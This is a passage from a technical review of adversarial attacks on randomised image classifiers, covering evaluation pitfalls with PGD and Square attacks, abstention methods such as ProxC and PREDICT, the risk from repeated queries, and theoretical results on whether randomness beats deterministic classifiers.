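At 8/255, PGD is the stronger attack on the network without noise, as expected of an attack with more information. On WCA-Net the Square attack is stronger, reducing accuracy to 49.0 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent under PGD. An attacker who knows the whole network can also run the Square attack, so accuracy against the best attack is at most 49.0 per cent. The PGD figure therefore probably overstates the network's robustness by more than 20 points.

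The accuracy figures under PGD are suspicious for another reason. When the allowed change grows from 1/255 to 8/255, WCA-Net's accuracy falls by only 2 points, while the accuracy of the network without noise falls from 45.3 per cent to zero.

Eustratiadis and colleagues test for misleading gradients using a published list of warning signs. They confirm that a multi-step attack beats a single-step one, that a PGD attack with no effective limit on its size reduces accuracy to zero, and that random perturbations seldom fool the network. Another warning sign is a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient attack. They conclude that the network passes this test, but they compare PGD only with attacks that alter one to five pixels. The network fails the test on their own Square results, which are the more relevant comparison because Square and PGD work under the same limit on pixel changes.

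The 49.0 per cent figure is also in some doubt. The Square attack runs the classifier many times while it searches. If it stops as soon as one draw gives a wrong label, some of its successes may be lucky draws on images that the network would usually label correctly. The paper does not report whether the final images were run again with fresh noise. If they were not, accuracy on a single fresh draw could be higher than 49.0 per cent. Accuracy under the Square attack also falls only from 51.7 to 48.8 per cent as the allowed change grows from 1/255 to 16/255, as we would expect if lucky draws account for part of the loss.

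### Attacking one set of draws and predicting with another

Däubener and Fischer cite WCA-Net among the randomised networks that stayed more robust even against stronger attacks, though they do not test it themselves. They explain such results geometrically. An attacker computes a perturbation from one set of draws, but the classifier labels the perturbed input with another. Each set of draws has its own decision boundary, so the attack targets a different boundary from the one used for the prediction.

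They first take scores that are linear in the input and assume that both sets of draws label the original input correctly. For one rival class, let g be the gap on the original input under the prediction draws, and G the length of that gap's gradient. Let θ be the angle between the perturbation and the direction in which the gap falls fastest. A perturbation of length d changes the gap to

g − d · G · cos θ

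If θ is 90 degrees or more, the attack does not reduce the gap at all, however long it is. Otherwise it fails if and only if

d < g/(G · cos θ)

and the classifier keeps the correct label if this holds for every rival. With g = 2 and G = 4, a perfectly aimed attack needs a length of 0.5. At an angle of 60 degrees it needs a length of 1.

Deep networks are not linear. If the gradient of the gap can change by at most L per unit of distance, it is enough that

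d < g/(G · cos θ + L · d/2)

provided the denominator is positive; if it is zero or negative, the attack cannot succeed. With L = 20, the attack at 60 degrees is certain to fail only up to a length of about 0.36 instead of 1. Däubener and Fischer assume the smoothness L for each class's score separately. The gradient of a gap between two such scores can change twice as fast, so on that assumption the safe version of the condition would have L · d in place of L · d/2.

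A test of both conditions used the first 100 FashionMNIST images and a Bayesian network smoothed to keep L below 20. The condition for smooth networks was far too strict, and the share of images that met it approached zero as the attacks grew. The linear condition matched the measured accuracy well for small perturbations, which suggests that the scores are roughly linear close to an image.

An attacker can aim better by averaging the gradient over more draws. Suppose the gradient of the gap has mean μ, and its variances over all the input coordinates add up to three times the squared length of μ. With many coordinates, the gradient from a single draw is then about twice as long as μ and points about 60 degrees away from it. An attack that uses one draw reduces the gap on average by half as much as an attack along μ. An attack that uses ten draws achieves 88 per cent of the full reduction,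 and one that uses 100 draws achieves 99 per cent. In Däubener and Fischer's experiments, accuracy under attack fell for every network as the attacker used more draws.

They emphasise that even an attacker with unlimited draws cannot reduce the angle to zero, because the prediction draws remain random, and they present this as a lasting advantage of randomness. Their algebra suggests that the advantage is smaller than it sounds. In the example, a perfectly estimated attack is still at 60 degrees to the gradient of a single prediction draw, but that gradient is twice as long as μ. The product G · cos θ, which determines how fast the gap falls, equals the length of μ on average, and the gap of the mean-logit prediction falls at the same rate under the same attack. Once the attacker takes enough draws, the angle gives single draws no extra protection on average, and they differ from the mean-logit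 prediction only in the spread of the gap around its mean.

Däubener and Fischer use the same cancellation to explain why the number of draws the classifier uses for its prediction hardly matters. Averaging more draws brings the prediction gradient closer to μ, which reduces the angle, but it also shortens the gradient. The table gives accuracy in per cent under a one-step attack that uses 100 draws. The perturbations have Euclidean length 1.5 on FashionMNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR10.

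| Network and data | 1 prediction draw | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, FashionMNIST | 35.8 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| Infinite mixture, FashionMNIST | 44.7 | 47.2 | 48.0 |
| Input noise, variance 0.05, FashionMNIST | 36.2 | 36.1 | 35.9 |
| Input noise, variance 0.1, FashionMNIST | 40.6 | 39.9 | 39.7 |
| Dropout of 0.3, CIFAR10 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 42.8 |
| Dropout of 0.6, CIFAR10 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

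Five of the six networks change by 1 point or less. The infinite mixture gains 3.3 points, and it also gained the most from averaging on unattacked images.

Because of the cancellation, the attack shifts the average gap by the same amount however many prediction draws there are. This alone does not explain the flat accuracies, because averaging also reduces the spread of the gap. Flips in opposite directions may cancel out, as on unattacked images, so many labels could still differ between a single draw and the average of 100.

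This also helps reconcile these results with those for WCA-Net, where averaging ten draws lowered accuracy under a one-step attack by 7.3 points. Averaging can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many attacked images lie on each side of a tie. WCA-Net is also the only one of these networks whose training rewards noise in the logits, so averaging removes noise that its other parameters have come to depend on. The comparison is loose because the two papers use different networks and limit perturbation size differently.

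Däubener and Fischer also compare pairs of networks that have the same design but differ in how much their predictions vary. With 100 prediction draws, the more variable network in each pair was 3.8 to 11.5 points more accurate under attack. They attribute this to the larger spread of its gradients. But its mean gradient was also shorter in every pair, which would make any classifier harder to attack. The two networks in each pair were also trained differently, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences.

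### Approving a label from the same draw

The theorems so far limit how much an attack can raise the error rate, but a user who takes only one draw cannot use them to reject a doubtful label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* adds a way to do so. ProxC-A, the version of its method that needs the least computation, uses a single noisy run both to produce the label and to decide whether to approve it.

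1. Collect n ordinary images, which need no labels, and record the label the network gives each of them without noise.
2. Add Gaussian noise once to each image, run the network again, and record the new label and its softmax probability.
3. For a given threshold, let k be the number of images whose noisy label differs from the noise-free label although its probability exceeds the threshold. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).
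4. For a new image, add noise once, run the network once, and return the label if its probability exceeds the threshold. Otherwise abstain.

Here α is the failure rate the user will tolerate and r is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker can make. Even under the worst such perturbation, the probability that the network approves a label different from the original image's noise-free label is guaranteed to be at most α.

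The threshold in step 3 keeps the failure rate on unattacked images below a limit smaller than α. If the average failure rate equals this limit before an attack, applying the smoothing formula as above gives exactly α after an attack of size r.

The stricter level falls quickly as r grows. With α = 5 per cent, σ = 0.5 and 500 calibration images, step 3 allows up to 24 changed labels at r = 0, 12 at r = 0.14 and only 1 at r = 0.5. At r = 0.75 the method can approve nothing, even if no labels change, because 1/501 is above the stricter level. It would need about 1,200 calibration images to approve anything at that radius.

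The paper's main ImageNet results are for another version, ProxC, which takes its label from a vote over 50 noisy runs and uses one more run to approve it. During calibration, ProxC counts an approval as safe if an ordinary smoothing certificate covers the image. The table shows the percentage of images that were approved or certified, and the percentage that were also labelled correctly, for a ResNet-50 network with α = 5 per cent and σ = 0.5.

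| Radius r | Approved, ProxC | Certified, smoothing | Approved and correct, ProxC | Certified and correct, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1 | 70.1 | 48.5 | 56.1 |
| 0.25 | 46.3 | 64.9 | 41.7 | 53.6 |
| 0.5 | 29.0 | 54.7 | 28.0 | 47.6 |

ProxC needs 51 runs for each new image, compared with 2,000 for the smoothing certificate. It keeps most of the certified accuracy at the smallest of these radii and little more than half at the largest. ProxC-A would need only one run, but its guarantee applies to a random label rather than to the vote.

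The saving comes from a weaker guarantee, which, like that of *RRISE*, holds only on average. The average here is over images, calibration sets and noise, so the guarantee could fail on every borderline input if these made up no more than 5 per cent of the total. According to the paper, the failure rate can exceed α within rare classes or particular regions of the input space. A single calibration set can also give a result above the limit, as with a vision transformer whose measured false-approval rate was 5.8 per cent at r = 0.

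As with PREDICT, α limits failures as a share of all inputs. If α is 5 per cent and the method approves half the inputs, up to 10 per cent of the approved labels may differ from the noise-free label. The noise-free label may itself be wrong, and the guarantee does not prevent an attacker from forcing the method to abstain. The guarantee also covers only one run per input, and an attacker who can resubmit the same image gets a new draw each time.

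## Repeated queries and the case for removing the randomness

Suppose a randomised spam filter lets one particular spam message through in 5 per cent of draws. A sender who tries once will probably fail, but each new attempt gets fresh noise. If a single draw is wrong with probability p and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a filter lets a message through with probability 0.05 on each independent try, the chance that it gets through at least once in 20 tries is 64 per cent. The sender doesn't need to know anything about the filter or change the message. Guarantees for a single draw, such as Pinot and colleagues' limit on how far an attack can raise the error rate, do not cover repeated tries.

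The table compares single draws with votes over 101 draws, for two classes.

| Chance that one draw is wrong | At least one error in 20 single draws | Chance that one vote is wrong | At least one error in 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | over 99.9% | 2% | 34% |
| 0.45 | over 99.9% | 16% | 97% |

Voting solves the problem for the spam message, but not for an input with p = 0.4. A vote over 1,001 draws would protect that input too, but an input with p = 0.47 would still get the wrong label in 3 per cent of votes, which gives a 44 per cent chance of at least one wrong label in 20 votes. However many draws the vote uses, some inputs are too close to a tie for voting to protect them.

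An attacker who can alter the input may be able to push it into this range without leaving the certified radius. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9, the radius is 0.64, and a perturbation of size 0.5 can lower the vote share to 0.61. A vote over 101 draws is then wrong about 1 per cent of the time, so an attacker who submits the input 20 times has about a 20 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong label. The certificate is still valid because it covers the majority over infinitely many draws, which has not changed.

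### Forcing a classifier to abstain

PREDICT, the voting procedure that can abstain, avoids most of these errors. At a vote share of 0.61, with 100 draws and α = 0.001, it abstains about 87 per cent of the time. But Cohen and colleagues warn about forced abstention, which may be what an attacker wants. If staff check every abstention by hand, an attacker could overload them without changing the winning class.

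Their remedy of certifying a minimum lead works within a radius that depends on how many draws PREDICT takes. For the same example, the table gives the approximate lead at which PREDICT rarely abstains and the radius within which the winner keeps that lead. The radius comes from the earlier formula for single draws, with q set to the vote share that gives that lead.

| Draws | Lead needed, percentage points | Radius |
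|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.60 |

Protection against forced abstention extends almost as far as the certificate for the label with 10,000 draws, but only a third as far with 100.

Resubmitting an input after an abstention also weakens PREDICT's guarantee, because α limits the chance of a wrong label only for a single run. At a vote share of 0.501, PREDICT with 100 draws returns the wrong label in about 1 run in 2,500. Someone who keeps resubmitting has an even chance of seeing a wrong label within about 1,700 runs.

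### Fixing the noise

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the weakness to repeated tries the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. In their scenario, one or more attackers submit the same input many times, see only the labels and need just one error. They consider this realistic where queries are cheap and carry little risk, and a single error is valuable.

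One solution is to set the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its noise, to the same value before every prediction. The classifier then adds the same noise each time, so identical inputs always get the same label.

One experiment measured the effect of repeated queries on randomised smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes of different sizes. These votes were used to calculate how often the classifier would label an image correctly on all N tries. With fixed noise, this accuracy does not depend on N. With fresh noise, it fell below the fixed-noise accuracy at every vote size tested, including the 100 draws that Cohen and colleagues used for prediction.

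Lucas and colleagues argue that a randomised classifier's chance of being right N times in a row can never exceed the deterministic version's accuracy. This is true on average over inputs and seeds, but not for every input. If single draws are right 95 per cent of the time on a particular input, fixing a randomly chosen seed has a 5 per cent chance of making that input's label permanently wrong. The filter would then block a wrongly labelled legitimate message every time the sender resubmitted it.

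Fixed noise might also make a classifier easier to attack, because the attacker can find out what the noise is. Lucas and colleagues tested this by running projected gradient descent (PGD) against fresh-noise and fixed-noise versions of three defences:

- Randomised smoothing had the same accuracy under attack in both versions once it used about five noisy copies per prediction.
- An energy-based defence, which adds noise to an image and then adjusts the image to look more like the training data, was nearly identical in both versions.
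- DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model, fell from 88 to 67 per cent accuracy. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns gave 83 per cent, and alternating between three matched the original.

They conclude that the robustness of these defences comes from averaging and noise removal, not from randomness. The first two results support this. The third is less clear, because DiffPure lost almost a quarter of its accuracy under attack. Fresh noise may have given real protection, or it may have made the attack's gradients less accurate, so that 88 per cent was an overestimate. Alternating between three patterns restores the accuracy but gives a persistent attacker up to three different draws. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 14 per cent.

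Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the noise also invalidates the smoothing certificate. The theorem concerns the average over all possible noise, but an attacker who knows the 100 samples in use can look for a perturbation that fools those samples. In their tests, knowing the samples gave the attacker almost no advantage once the classifier used at least five of them. A stronger attack might still succeed, and only a proof could rule that out.

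Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, say that their procedure can make any robust randomised classifier deterministic while preserving its robustness and certificates. They want this because important decisions call for a consistent label and certified radius. They tested the procedure on a defence called Random Projection Filters and report that it also improved robustness against several attacks.

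Whether a certificate can survive fixed noise depends partly on how many noise samples we fix. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are 256^3072 possible images. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality says that the vote share of the losing class over n random noise samples exceeds its true share by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). If we add up these probabilities over all possible images, the total is below 1 when

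n > 3,072 · ln 256 / (2t²)

For t = 0.1, this is about 852,000 samples. With two classes, some fixed set of that size therefore gives the correct majority on every image where the losing class has a true share below 0.4, even if the attacker knows the whole set. An ordinary prediction uses only 100 samples, and this guarantee still doesn't cover the borderline images. Halving t to cover images closer to a tie quadruples the number of samples.

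### Testing a classifier without randomness

Lucas and colleagues give several reasons why deterministic classifiers are easier to test. Gradient attacks rely on the classifier's loss changing smoothly with the input, and fresh noise hides whether it does. The noise also interferes with attacks that use only the classifier's outputs, which are a standard check for misleading gradients. Testers often have to design a new attack for each kind of randomness, and if they fail to find errors, they cannot tell whether the classifier is robust or the attack was poor.

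Without noise, testers can also search by brute force. Lucas and colleagues choose one to six directions in which to change an image and test a grid of points along them, up to a set distance. They then run PGD and random sampling in the same directions. If the grid search finds errors that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading.

They tried this on an undefended network and on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that earlier work had shown to have misleading gradients. The table gives the number of vulnerable images each method found as a percentage of those found by at least one method.

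| Method | Undefended network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 98 | 95 |
| Random sampling | 99 | 88 |
| PGD, one run | 92 | 63 |
| PGD, 20 runs | 100 | 91 |

After 20 runs, PGD missed none of the vulnerable images on the undefended network but still missed 9 per cent on the defended one. The search covers at most six of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions, so it can reveal a faulty attack but cannot show that a classifier is safe. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible and also testing a deterministic version of any defence that uses it.

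### Can randomness beat every deterministic classifier?

Removing the randomness would be a mistake if randomised classifiers could withstand attacks that defeat every deterministic classifier. Theorists have proved results for and against this possibility, but under different assumptions about the attacker.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that a random mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier. The result is for two-class problems, with an attacker who knows both classifiers in the mixture and how often each is used. The attacker does not randomise and incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each input changed. In a second version, the penalty depends on the size of the change. The proof takes any deterministic classifier, finds the best attack on it, and adds a second classifier that is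 the best response to that attack. If the first classifier has a large enough share of the mixture, the error rate the attacker causes, minus the penalties, is lower against the mixture than against the first classifier alone.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, a mixture of two networks was 55 per cent accurate under the PGD attack, compared with 42 per cent for a single network trained on attacked images. On ordinary images the mixture was slightly less accurate, at 80 per cent compared with 83. The 55 per cent is best treated as a historical figure, because Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) write in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that later work found existing ensembles of this kind more vulnerable than first claimed.

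Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, reach the opposite conclusion for two-class problems. Their attacker knows everything about the classifier except the noise in the next draw, can make unlimited queries to plan the attack, and can change any input by up to a set distance without penalty. They measure the expected error of one draw on the attacked input. They prove that for every randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust.

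The deterministic classifier compares the vote share of one class with a threshold. Suppose an attacker can raise the wrong class's vote share on an input to at most 0.3. A single draw is then wrong 30 per cent of the time. A threshold classifier is wrong only if it accepts the wrong class at a share of 0.3 or less, which is true of 30 per cent of the possible thresholds. These two proportions match for every input, so the adversarial risk averaged over all thresholds equals that of a single draw (or is lower, for some unusual classifiers), and at least one threshold must do as well as the average. The best threshold need not be one half, the threshold used by the ordinary majority vote. Markov's inequality guarantees only that the majority vote has at most twice the adversarial risk of a single draw.

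The two theorems are compatible because the attacker incurs a penalty, λ, for altering an input. Suppose λ = 0.6 and an attack fools a mixture half the time. The expected gain of 0.5 is less than the penalty, so the attacker does not alter the input. If the same attack always fooled a deterministic classifier, it would have a net gain of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Randomness deters the attacker because the penalty applies even when the attack fails. But if the attacker can submit the altered input twice and incur the penalty only once, the chance of success rises to 75 per cent and the attack is worthwhile again.

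The threshold classifier may also be impractical. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that when the randomised classifier adds noise to its input, the threshold classifier is a smoothed classifier with an adjustable threshold. Computing its label requires the exact vote share, but for a deep network engineers can only estimate that share by sampling. If they draw fresh samples for each query, labels will still flip for inputs whose vote share is near the threshold.

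Randomness can help when engineers can use only a limited set of classifiers. Suppose two classifiers can each be fooled on the same input, but only by different perturbations. An attacker who has to choose one perturbation can then fool only one of them, so a random choice between the two is right part of the time. In one small example from the 2023 paper, every linear classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/3, but an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. This advantage disappears if the attacker can try repeatedly, because they can resubmit the perturbation that fools one classifier until the system picks that classifier. The risk then eventually rises to at least 1/3.

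The theorem about thresholds fails with more than two classes. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, illustrate this with five equally likely inputs, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbours to the same point, so a deterministic classifier must get at least one of each pair wrong. It can protect only two of the five inputs, so its risk is 3/5. A randomised classifier can choose equally between the two classes wherever neighbours overlap, so each input is wrong half the time and the risk is 1/2. With only two classes, such a ring must alternate between them and so have an even number of inputs. A deterministic classifier can then protect every second input, which also gives a risk of 1/2.

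For other constructed data sets, the difference between the best deterministic and the best randomised risk can approach 1/2. The 2025 paper proves that randomness can help only where certain patterns of overlap occur, including rings like this one, but these patterns do not guarantee that it will. These results cover finite sets of inputs and do not show how much randomness would help on real images. They also apply to an attacker with only one try per input. In the five-input ring, an attacker with two tries succeeds 75 per cent of the time against this randomised classifier, but at most 60 per cent against the best deterministic one.

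### Comparing the practical remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same noise for every input | Different labels for an identical input | Permanent errors, attacks aimed at the known noise, loss of the usual certificate |
| Stored answers | Different labels for an identical input | Permanent errors, fresh draws for slightly altered copies |
| A limit on queries | Long series of tries | Errors within the limit, attackers with several accounts |
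| A vote with fresh noise | Most errors on inputs far from a tie | Errors near a tie, extra computation |

Using the same noise for every input handles slightly altered copies of an image better than storing answers does. If an attacker changes one pixel by one step, a system that stores answers treats the result as a new image and draws new noise. With fixed noise, the change alters the label only if the image was already very close to the fixed classifier's decision boundary. Generating the seed from the image would lose this advantage, because any change to the image would produce new noise. A fixed seed also has no effect on noise from analog hardware or rounding.

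A query limit has to be strict to be useful by itself. With p = 0.05, five queries give a 23 per cent chance of at least one error. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent requires p to be no more than about 0.002. For a Gaussian gap, this means m/s must be at least about 2.9, and borderline inputs have a much lower m/s.

Neither fixed noise nor stored answers stop an attacker who can choose among many different inputs. If the attacker has 20 spam messages, each with a 5 per cent chance of being mislabelled, one will get through on average, and it will keep getting through. Voting reduces this risk because it lowers the chance of an error on each message that is not close to a tie.

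The remedies can be combined. A system can take a vote with fresh noise the first time it sees an input, then store the result. If the vote is too close to call, the system should store the abstention too and send the input to a person. Otherwise, a user could resubmit the input until the system returned a label. Altered copies would still get fresh votes, so a limit on near-identical submissions would also help.
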